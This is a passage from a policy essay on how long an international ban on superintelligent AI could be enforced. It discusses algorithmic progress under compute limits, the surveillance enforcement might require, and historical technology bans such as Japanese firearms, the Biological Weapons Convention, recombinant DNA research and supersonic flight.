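where β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones are used up, and λ how much extra experiments help. If E grows exponentially then A eventually does too, which is roughly what has happened. If a ban froze E, methods would go on improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. Solving the equation for a constant E gives

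A(t) = A0 (1 + βrt)^(1/β)

where r is the growth rate at the start. If progress starts at 3× a year (r = ln 3), a 10,000-fold gain takes about 180 years when β is 0.5 and about 9,000 years when β is 1. These values of β are only illustrations. They show that the formula R0 / g^t, with its constant g, may be the wrong one to use for a ban that works.

Whitfill and colleagues designed the model to study slower growth in compute. It assumes that only experimental compute limits progress, which they acknowledge is contestable. If clever researchers, or AI systems doing research, could make up for a shortage of chips, methods would improve faster than the model implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same uncertainty as a question of whether experimental compute and the abilities of AI models are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use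 without more of the other. If they are, experimental compute is a bottleneck.

Peter Barnett's paper is the sceptics' best evidence. He listed 36 innovations used in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out how much compute the original researchers had needed for each. About half would have been possible with no more compute than training GPT-2 took in 2019, or with no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed hardware for testing but very few operations. The transformer took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s could do the same computation in about forty minutes, and the MIRI draft would let anyone do 250 times as much without reporting it.

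Peter Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as laws. He counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures and later tests at a larger scale. The compute used to develop a typical innovation is also rising by about 2.5× a year, so a limit would affect more innovations in future. But scarcity might lead researchers to use compute more efficiently and to favour methods that suit small machines, which are the methods that would weaken a ban most.

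These results are compatible if ideas are easy to come up with but hard to test without large experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at a small scale and then fail at a large one. A clandestine group might therefore have many promising ideas but no way to tell which of them work. A limit on compute that left research free would probably slow progress only moderately. A ban that also ended publication, funding and large experiments might slow it far more, and the estimates of 3× a year and above are probably too high for that case. A figure as low as 1.15× seems to require a ban that works nearly everywhere.

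Progress might slow even without a ban. In the 1970s computer scientists discovered 23 new families of algorithms and improved 34 percent of the existing ones, according to *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021). Both figures fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms were already as good as they could be or because researchers had found the easy improvements first.

Better data is harder for enforcers to deal with. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared how much models and their training text have improved since GPT-2. They say a naive interpretation of their result is that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from collecting and filtering text better. If that is even partly right, a ban would have to cover work that looks much like running a search engine. Existing models can also write training text, and the MIRI draft would let people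 keep using them.

### What a ban would erode, and what it could not recall

Chips wear out, which helps the enforcers. A secret project that hid a stock of chips at the start of a ban would have trouble replacing them. If a tenth of them failed each year, the project would lose half its computing power in a little under seven years. If methods improved by 1.15× a year, the compute it needed would halve in five years, so the two effects would nearly cancel out. At 3× a year, the compute needed would halve in under eight months, and the failures would hardly matter. The draft lets factories go on making chips for legal data centres under inspection, so the total computing power of those centres would shrink only if the Council capped production tightly enough.

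Expertise would fade as well. Companies keep many of their methods secret, and a large training run depends on people who know how to keep thousands of chips working together. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers' private techniques can make a difference of up to 61× in the compute needed for a given capability. At 3× a year, that is nearly four years of progress. If a ban scattered the best team and nobody kept its records, a later group might have to rediscover much of what it knew. After thirty years, most of the original engineers would have retired, and few younger people would have trained a large model. However, a company might give its secret methods to its government for safekeeping before it closed.

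A ban could not withdraw the model weights and training methods that are already public. A group that began work decades into a ban would start from these, and it could use the old models to write code and suggest experiments. Anything lost during the ban might delay the project by some years, but it would not return AI research to where it was in 2012.

Studying old models could also weaken a ban. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they expect people to learn enough from these models to build AI far more cheaply long before they learn enough to make it safe. If so, some of the safety research a ban is meant to allow time for would also shorten the time the ban stays effective.

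### Why the limits would have to tighten

To keep the same margin of safety, officials would have to divide the compute limit by g every year. At 3× a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7×10^19 after ten years. Based on Scher and colleagues' figures, one H100 could perform that many operations in about five hours. At the slower rate of 1.15× a year, the limit after ten years would still be 2.5×10^23, which only a substantial cluster could reach in a reasonable time. After fifty years, it would be about 9×10^20, which one H100 could reach in about ten days.

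According to *The Closing Window* (2026), this approach stops working once dangerous training fits on clusters too small to monitor. Until then, officials can respond to better methods by lowering the threshold. After that, lowering it outlaws the training but doesn't help officials detect it. If one consumer graphics card were enough, controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

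A fixed limit on computing power becomes harder to enforce as hardware gets cheaper. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the price of computation kept falling by a factor of 1.3 a year, equally powerful hardware would cost about $36,000 after ten years and $2,600 after twenty, which is what some people already pay for a home computer. Officials could reduce the allowance from 16 chips to one or two, but they would then be regulating equipment that people buy for games and video editing. Developers could also more easily divide a forbidden project among many small sites or pass it off as permitted work.

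The alternative is to stop hardware from improving. Few factories can make advanced chips, so a government could limit how many they produce or how powerful each one may be. It could also require chips to count their operations and enforce a limit on use. The MIRI draft restricts research only on AI chips, but these differ from other processors in degree, and an ordinary processor that kept improving would eventually match today's AI chips. A ban meant to last a century would probably have to slow down computing in general, depriving hospitals, carmakers and phone buyers of better hardware.

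Control over chip-making would not be enough by itself either. It could limit the number of powerful computers, but not R(t), the number of operations that a dangerous system requires. If methods kept improving, R(t) could eventually fall so low that machines people already owned when the ban began would be powerful enough. The government would then have to collect those machines or rely entirely on its restrictions on research.

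## How much surveillance a lasting ban would need

If a home computer could train a dangerous system, a government enforcing a ban would have to know what people did with their home computers. Some critics conclude that a long ban would lead to a world police state. They argue that dangerous training will eventually become cheap, and that governments can reliably prevent a cheap activity only by watching everyone who might attempt it. The surveillance would have to cover the world, they say, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens could shelter a forbidden project.

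### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The argument draws on a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Suppose the American government had found out early and banned research in nuclear physics. It could not have explained the ban without giving away the secret. Some of the students forced out of physics would have guessed the reason. Sooner or later somebody would have published the method, perhaps to impress colleagues or to protest against the ban. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that a real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

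His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
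- People and states have very varied motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

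He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it |
| 2a | A few powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to, as in a nuclear standoff where whoever strikes first wins |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming |
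| 0 | The technology has a hidden danger, and even cautious, well-coordinated people go ahead because they think it is safe |

Surveillance of the whole population is central only to Type 1. Bostrom places a race to build superintelligence in Type 2a, because a leading developer might launch an unsafe system rather than lose its lead to someone more reckless. He thinks the main remedy for that type is global governance, and that stronger domestic surveillance could make matters worse. His argument for watching everyone therefore doesn't apply to AI while only a few companies and governments can afford to build the most powerful systems, but it would start to apply if individuals could build them too. Superintelligence would then be harder to prevent in one respect than Bostrom's easy bomb, because the builder would not need to wish anyone harm, only to want money and wrongly believe that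 the system was safe.

### The freedom tag

To show what preventing a Type 1 disaster could require, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to the cloud, where AI software looks for suspicious activity. If the software finds any, a "freedom officer" reviews the recording and can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it could cover everyone for less than 1 percent of world GDP.

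Although the names are satirical, Bostrom seriously argues that extremely effective policing and strong global governance would together protect civilisation against most of the vulnerabilities he describes. He counts this as one reason to develop both, but explicitly declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as monitoring biology laboratories more closely.

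Bostrom thinks halting technology in general is hopeless, though he favours avoiding some especially dangerous lines of work. He intends the tag to make it safe for other research to continue, not to enforce a research ban. Using it to enforce a ban would be harder than using it to catch bomb-makers. Software could learn to recognise someone assembling a bomb, but a person inventing a better training method looks like any other programmer. Even if the tag recorded everything she typed, someone would still have to work out whether it was an advance.

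### The argument against an indefinite pause

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett uses the freedom tag to illustrate what enforcing a lasting ban might involve. He points out that the cost of training is falling, and that once somebody has trained a human-level system, others could copy it cheaply and perhaps run it on consumer devices. He also thinks that halting progress in training methods would require a police force to suppress "what is ordinarily considered free speech".

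Barnett's conclusion is more cautious than its reputation suggests. He writes that a global police state is "plausibly" the only way to sustain a ban for more than a few decades, and says this depends on hard questions about how well humanity can coordinate. He would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence fell far short of showing that.

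He also worries that a totalitarian culture could persist after the ban ended, and gives the former East Germany as an example. Decades after reunification, people there are still more likely than those in the west to vote for socialist politicians. This doesn't fully support his worry. It shows that a regime can affect how people vote long after it has gone, but those people are voting in a working democracy.

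Nora Belrose, who took part in the same debate, doubts in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that governments could agree on a global pause. She argues that if they did, enforcing it would make permanent global tyranny unacceptably likely, though she leaves most of the case for this claim to Barnett. She adds that illegal laboratories in countries with a pause could rent computers in countries without one. Neither she nor Barnett estimates the probability of tyranny, which is needed to weigh that risk against the risk of an AI catastrophe.

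### MIRI's reply

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban today would not need to be particularly invasive, because cutting-edge AI takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. They point out that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They accept that in ten years a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development if chips and algorithms keep improving, so they propose stopping that improvement now.

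That makes the cost of training depend partly on policy, whereas Barnett mostly projects existing trends. But it doesn't refute his argument over longer periods, and Yudkowsky and Soares hardly claim it does, since they think keeping the regime forever would probably take draconian control. Barnett and the two of them still disagree about how many decades a government could keep training expensive by milder means.

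Scher and colleagues offer a different defence in the MIRI draft. They concede that a government could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers, but they think the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. Their reason is that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This comparison is weaker than it looks. MIRI wants a ban mainly because nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obey, so the danger they describe arises in an outcome they consider unlikely. The comparison should be more persuasive to people who expect researchers to solve that technical problem.

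### Have past bans needed police states?

Governments have suppressed many technologies without watching everyone. American regulators kept tightening the rules for nuclear power, and the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990. Opposition from scientists and activists has held back even research into geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Because of medical rules, researchers rarely infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine. China arrested a scientist who had edited the genes of human embryos. In each case, the rest of society carried on as before. The work didn't simply move abroad either, because a new field needs investors, skilled people and customers in one place, and few countries can offer all three.

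These cases are good evidence that a long prohibition need not end in dystopia, but weaker evidence that mild enforcement would be enough for AI. Nobody can hide a nuclear power station, and a company that built one illegally could not sell the electricity. Geoengineering offers little profit. The Chinese scientist had already produced gene-edited children when the authorities arrested him. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons in secret after signing a treaty against them, and a single violation of that kind could defeat a ban on superintelligence.

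Ordinary laws can work even when some people break them. As Bostrom notes, many states try to prevent murder and none has eliminated it. For most purposes, then, governments can control cheap activities without watching everyone. It is more plausible that they would need to watch everyone when even one violation is too many.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the number of people who could break the ban. Let N be the number of groups able to build a dangerous system, q the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and d the share of attempts that the authorities stop. If the attempts are independent, the ban's hazard rate is about

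h ≈ Nq(1 − d)

as long as the result is small. Suppose 20 companies and governments have the means, and each has a 1 percent chance of trying each year. To keep the hazard rate at 1 percent, the authorities must stop 95 percent of attempts. Now suppose that a million people have the means and only one in 10,000 tries each year. That makes 100 attempts a year, and the authorities must stop 99.99 percent of them. (All of these inputs are invented.)

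No police force stops 99.99 percent of a crime that people can commit in private. But the number of attempts matters as much as the share that is stopped, and a government can reduce that number without surveillance. A ban takes away the salaries, prestige and legal customers that draw people into AI research. If that cut attempts from 100 a year to one, stopping 99 percent of them would be enough.

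### Three levels of enforcement

How closely a government has to watch people depends on how much computation a dangerous system requires. The rough boundaries in this table are based on the H100 speed given in the MIRI draft and assume that a good home computer is a tenth as fast.

| FLOP needed to train a dangerous system | Smallest practical equipment | Enforcement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Well above 10^24 | A large cluster | Licensing of chip plants and data centres, plus some monitoring of researchers |
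| 10^22 to 10^24 | 16 H100s, running for between a week and two years | Tracking of small chip purchases and much wider monitoring of researchers |
| Below 10^22 | A home computer, running for about three years or less | Monitoring of the whole population, or of every capable computer |

Suppose again that superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. If methods improved by 3× a year, the requirement would fall to 10^22 FLOP in about 13 years. At 1.15× a year, the same drop would take about a century. Faster hardware and ways of linking many small clusters over the internet would shorten both periods.

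**Licensing of plants and data centres** resembles the control of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and few people outside the industry ever meet an inspector. This is possible because a bomb requires material that is hard to produce. The same approach to AI could be fairly unobtrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could read a data centre's code temporarily, learn how the chips behave during permitted work, and then detect departures from it without seeing the code again. The main difference is that the computation needed for a dangerous AI keeps falling, whereas a bomb will always need kilograms of material.

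**Monitoring of researchers** would have to start well before dangerous training fits on small clusters, because it is meant to prevent that. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett argues that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. That number would grow as the equipment got cheaper, since people with less skill and money could contribute.

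The closest existing model is the control of dangerous pathogens. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous ones must register, and their staff must pass background checks. Pathogens can be grown from a small sample, much as AI models can be copied, so inspectors can't rely on weighing the stock. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers never own the machines that make it. Peter Barnett makes a similar proposal for AI, in which small users would rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.

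Researchers could still move to a country that refused to cooperate, and governments might not let foreign inspectors into classified laboratories. Monitoring researchers would also achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

**Monitoring the whole population** has no real precedent in arms control, but it might begin gradually. Peter Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for traffic between small clusters secretly training a model together, though he thinks skilled operators might evade detection. To find these few clusters, the providers would have to analyse the traffic of many innocent customers.

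A ban could also come to need this much surveillance suddenly. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few can run it once it is trained. The weights of the largest public models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If someone trained a dangerous model and its weights leaked, the authorities would have to control every machine able to run it, even if training another still took a huge data centre. Deleting the original would not reassure anyone, because developers make many copies during training and nobody knows how to prove that all of them are gone.

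### Could governments monitor computers instead of people?

Even at the third level, a government might not need cameras around people's necks. It could require every capable chip to report how it was being used or to block forbidden work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses such controls and the fear that governments would misuse them. It points out that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much the chips would add. That offers little reassurance in countries whose governments lack those powers. Machines made before the rule would not have the controls, so police would have to search homes for them or persuade people to hand them in.

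A world government is not strictly necessary either, since each state could police its own territory under a treaty. But Bostrom's argument implies that states would have little freedom in how they did this. If one unmonitored person could cause a global disaster, other states would regard a country that protected its citizens' privacy much as they now regard one that shelters terrorists. Even a country with elections and courts might be unable to choose less surveillance.

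### The trouble with mild and harsh enforcement

A government that respected privacy could license data centres and interview researchers, but it would struggle once ordinary computers were powerful enough to develop superintelligent AI. Scher and colleagues are not sure that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think doing so would be morally undesirable. The ban might then remain law while the government had no acceptable way to enforce it.

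Waiting to see whether harsher measures are necessary is also risky, because a system like the freedom tag would take many years to build, and Bostrom warns that there might be only days between a dangerous discovery and its misuse. He considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Designers could require several independent bodies to consent before anyone saw the data. He accepts that merely having the system could make oppression more likely, since a later government might remove the safeguards.

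A harsh government could enforce the ban for longer, at least while it stayed in power. It could also use the same surveillance tools to find its opponents. Bostrom adds that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

Harsh enforcement could endanger the ban. To interpret recordings from billions of people, the authorities would need AI systems and a vast number of chips, and no outsider could inspect them. If the rulers or their successors wanted superintelligence, they would already have much of the hardware, and they could arrest anyone who tried to stop them.

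## What past technology bans show

No government has yet tried to stop all AI research, so the evidence on how long a government could do so comes from other technologies. The table lists six cases.

| Technology | Prohibition | Who imposed it | Duration | How well it held | Why it ended or lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | No general ban, but limits on carrying weapons, licences for guns and control of gun-making | Toyotomi Hideyoshi, then the Tokugawa shoguns | 1588 to the 1860s | Villagers kept thousands of guns but rarely shot at people | Peace reduced the need for weapons |
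| Biological weapons | Developing, making or stockpiling them | Governments, by treaty | In force since 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly broke it until about 1992 | Most armies see little use for the weapons |
| Human cloning and heritable genome editing | Starting a pregnancy with a cloned or edited embryo | Dozens of national governments | Mostly since the 1990s | No confirmed clones, three known gene-edited children | Medical risk, moral objections and few customers |
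| Recombinant DNA | Some gene-splicing experiments | Scientists, voluntarily | July 1974 to February 1975 | No known breaches | Scientists agreed on safety precautions |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Running nuclear power stations | The German parliament | Laws of 2002 and 2011, complete since April 2023 | Fully, after a short delay | Public opposition and other sources of electricity |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land | Flying faster than sound without special permission | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Since 1973 | Very well | Nobody could control the noise. A repeal is now under way |

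### Firearms in Japan

Only the Japanese case appears to cover centuries, and it is famous because of a mistaken account. Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, claimed in a 1979 book that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two hundred years after 1637. Campaigners on both sides of the American gun debate have repeated his claim. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, compared it with Japanese historians' archival findings and found that very little of it was accurate.

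In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered farmers to hand over their swords, spears, bows and guns. But another article of the same edict mentioned only swords, and his officials concentrated on those. They wanted to make it obvious who belonged to the warrior class, so they cared more about who wore a sword in public than about who kept a gun at home. Villagers needed guns to deal with the boar and deer that ate their crops. After a revolt in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639. In 1687 the villagers of the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. The 955 households around Shiiba mountain owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

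The Japanese kept guns but largely stopped shooting at one another. Under a 1610 ordinance, the authorities would annihilate any village whose people used guns in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also came to an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. Villages checked the character of anyone who wanted a gun, and in one recorded case they took a man's gun because they thought him selfish. Peace made this restraint easier because villagers no longer had to defend themselves against raiders.

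Japan's shoguns restricted gun-making, and the country's guns changed little for two centuries. But the shoguns faced no foreign war and few serious rebellions, so they had little reason to want better guns. When Western warships arrived in the 1850s, Japanese lords began buying modern weapons.

Japan's real gun ban is much more recent. From 1945 the American occupation forces made the government confiscate civilians' weapons, including nearly 400,000 rifles in the first few months. Enomoto traces today's strict law to that programme rather than to any ancient dislike of guns. Japan has kept the general prohibition since it regained independence in 1952, so a ban can outlast the foreigners who imposed it. But this ban doesn't apply to the army or the police, and nobody had to stop developing guns.

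### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and now has more than 180 members, which promise not to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969, when it had nuclear weapons and many officials doubted that germs would be much use in battle. The treaty has no inspectors. A fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for bombs, and negotiators in the early 1970s saw no practical way to check which a factory was doing.

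The Soviet Union was one of the three official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention. At about the time it joined, it began expanding its own biological weapons programme under the cover of Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian pharmaceutical institutes. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no inside account until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

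The treaty is more than fifty years old, but the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that mattered most, broke it almost immediately. For well over a decade, anyone who judged the ban by whether it was still law would have missed the violation. The case also weakens the idea that a police state would solve the enforcement problem, because close surveillance of Soviet citizens helped keep the banned programme secret.

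The treaty has still achieved something. The American programme stayed closed, and no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons.

### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and within a few years many governments had banned human cloning. Many also forbid heritable genome editing, which means changing an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants would inherit. But the bans do not cover every country. In 2005 the United Nations could agree only on a non-binding declaration against human cloning, and the United States has no federal law that expressly forbids it.

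Bans on human cloning and heritable gene editing have held even as the techniques improved. Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys by the same method, yet nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. The known exception for gene editing is He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then made such work a specific crime. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, which may have deterred imitators as much as the sentence did, since a researcher who breaks the rule for fame loses the respect of the people he wants to impress.

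In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett treats these bans as examples of moratoriums that turn into indefinite prohibitions, and writes that it is unclear whether governments will ever lift them unless enforcement becomes infeasible. But most people give up little by obeying them. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by screening embryos instead of editing them, and a clone would take twenty years to grow up, so cloning has little immediate use. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, so these bans may soon become harder to maintain.

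### The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer might escape, although no such accident had happened. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

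In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US government issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years, when the feared accidents did not occur. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria.

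The pause on recombinant DNA research is the best example of scientists stopping before anyone came to harm, but it was also easy to keep. The field was small, its leaders knew one another, and hardly any companies had invested in it. The delay lasted only a few months. The scientists could also see how to meet the condition for starting again, by using bacteria that die outside the laboratory. Nobody can yet describe an equivalent safeguard for AI.

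Barnett divides moratoriums into those that are soon lifted and those that become indefinite bans, but two of his examples don't fit neatly into either group. He counts the American government's 2014 pause on research that makes viruses more dangerous as one that ended quickly. That pause ended in 2017, but President Trump ordered another in 2025. Barnett also cites the 1958 halt to nuclear testing as a moratorium that became law, through the partial test ban treaty of 1963. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed. France and China never joined the treaty and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

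### Nuclear power in Germany and elsewhere

Germany's closure of its nuclear plants is the clearest case of a rich country giving up a valuable technology. Social Democrats and Greens passed a phase-out law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, when the country's 17 reactors supplied more than a fifth of its electricity. It changed course after the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, taking the oldest reactors offline within days and then legislating to close the rest by the end of 2022. An energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures until 15 April 2023.

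By then polls showed that most Germans opposed the closures, which went ahead anyway. Friedrich Merz, whose party had wanted to keep the last reactors running, became chancellor in 2025 and did not reopen them. Their owners were already dismantling them and did not want to restart them. This supports Barnett's view that a prohibition can acquire a momentum of its own. It also suggests why MIRI considered a version of its treaty that would scrap existing chips and factories, since a new government finds it harder to reverse a ban once the equipment is gone.

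Nuclear phase-outs in other countries have been less durable. After a referendum in 1980, the Swedish parliament set 2010 as the deadline for closing the country's reactors. In 2010, it voted to allow new ones. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed it in May 2025. South Korea's phase-out began in 2017 and ended when a new president took office in 2022. In 2012, the Japanese government planned to phase out nuclear power by the end of the 2030s, but the next government dropped the plan. In January 2026, the company that had run the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at another site.

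Italy stopped generating nuclear power in 1990 after a referendum, and voters rejected a revival in 2011. In 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to allow new plants. Swiss voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017, and their government proposed lifting it in 2025.

Sweden, Belgium, South Korea and Japan still had usable reactors when they reversed their nuclear phase-outs. Italy had none and has taken much longer. Governments usually changed course because of energy prices, security of supply and climate targets. These ordinary political pressures ended South Korea's phase-out within five years, and they are far weaker than the pressure a government would face if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

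### Supersonic flight over the United States

The American ban on civil supersonic flight grew out of opposition to the sonic boom, the loud crack people on the ground hear from the shock waves of an aircraft flying faster than sound. In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom to stop the government's plan for a supersonic airliner, according to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* The airliner was the most expensive project in the history of American commercial aviation up to that time. Congress stopped funding it in 1971, and the FAA introduced the ban two years later.

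In 1973, officials banned flying faster than sound to protect people from sonic booms, according to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). They restricted speed rather than booms themselves because the technology of the time could not monitor or control a boom well enough, and researchers could not say what level was acceptable. The MIRI draft limits training compute for much the same reason. The 1973 officials thought aircraft might one day fly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground, and they allowed test flights by special permission partly to let someone demonstrate it.

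Ten presidents from both parties have held office under the U.S. ban on civilian supersonic flight over land. The FAA extended the ban in 1978 to stop aircraft over the sea from sending sonic booms onto the coast. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, crossed the Atlantic until 2003 but had to slow below the speed of sound before it reached land.

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The FAA missed that deadline and published a proposal on 2 July 2026. It would let aircraft fly at any speed if the boom added no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the air pressure at the ground. Concorde's added about 2. One way to meet this limit is to fly at a speed and altitude at which the atmosphere bends the boom back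 upwards, according to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). The agency hopes to finish the rule by mid-2027.

Until then the ban and its exception for tests stay in force. The FAA's *Petition for Authorization To Exceed Mach 1* (2026) records a test permission for the aircraft company Hermeus. Members of both parties in Congress are also sponsoring a bill that would set legal deadlines for the change.

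Popular Science objects that the FAA wants to lift the ban before anyone has tested how communities respond to the new aircraft. NASA's experimental X-59, which makes a thump of about 75 decibels instead of a boom, is supposed to provide some of that evidence. It has made more than 40 flights, but NASA has yet to fly it over communities and study their reactions, according to The News International's *NASA’s X-59 quiet supersonic jet crosses the US from California to Florida*. The FAA could answer that its proposed limit is meant to keep booms from reaching the ground, so residents should have little to react to.

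A ban on superintelligence could face the same kind of challenge once a company claimed to have solved the safety problem. Officials can check an aircraft maker's claim by measuring the pressure on the ground, but they have no comparable way to check whether an AI will behave well once it is more capable than its testers.

### How much restraint goes unrecorded

Matthijs Maas thinks there are many more cases of technological restraint than most people suppose. He has drawn up a preliminary list of about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation. His essay for Verfassungsblog, a legal forum, describes several. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon, even though an attempt to ban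 it by treaty had failed. Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they considered or began.

He thinks even a list that long is probably an undercount, partly because people remember the weapons that states built. A weapon that nobody built may also leave only a file in an archive, or no public record at all, and it may be so absent from the modern world that no historian thinks to ask whether anyone considered it.

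He accepts that officials sometimes gave up a project because they thought it would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In other cases, infighting or political instability ended the project. He claims only that in a few cases officials acted out of real concern about risk, treaty commitments, their country's reputation or public opinion. He thinks these cases show that something other than technical failure can stop a technology, and that law might therefore help.

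Maas's argument about missing records is plausible, but his list also contains cases that don't belong there. It includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but if Enomoto is right, there was no such ban. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to the masculine image of petrol cars and to drivers' wish to tour, though poor batteries would explain much of it. He also includes delays in which nobody chose to hold back, such as the five thousand years that weavers went without the flying shuttle because nobody had thought of it.

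Even a complete record of unbuilt technologies would show only how often governments decline to start or finish a project, not how long a ban lasts. A ban on superintelligence would also have to survive after researchers learned that it was feasible to build, and perhaps after another country had nearly succeeded. When nobody comes close to finishing a technology, nobody learns whether other countries would have kept holding back if someone had.

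The three features that Maas finds weak or missing in AI are a long wait for any profit, control by a single institution and public dislike. The difference in profit is clearest, because AI companies sell each model while they work on the next. Public dislike may have grown since he wrote in 2022, given how many people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence. He adds that AI lacks many of the features that have helped states agree on joint bans, and that its military and civilian uses are hard to separate.

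### The objection that nobody wanted these technologies much

Sceptics can accept all of Maas's cases and still doubt that they apply to superintelligent AI. Governments have mostly given up things that were unprofitable, easy to replace or of little military use. Generals with nuclear weapons didn't need anthrax, and airlines already had jets that were slower than supersonic ones but far cheaper to run. Even now, the only savings the FAA can quantify from ending its ban on supersonic flight over land are about $2.4 million in paperwork. If governments are rarely seriously tempted to lift a ban, the fact that it has lasted is little evidence of what they would do if they were.

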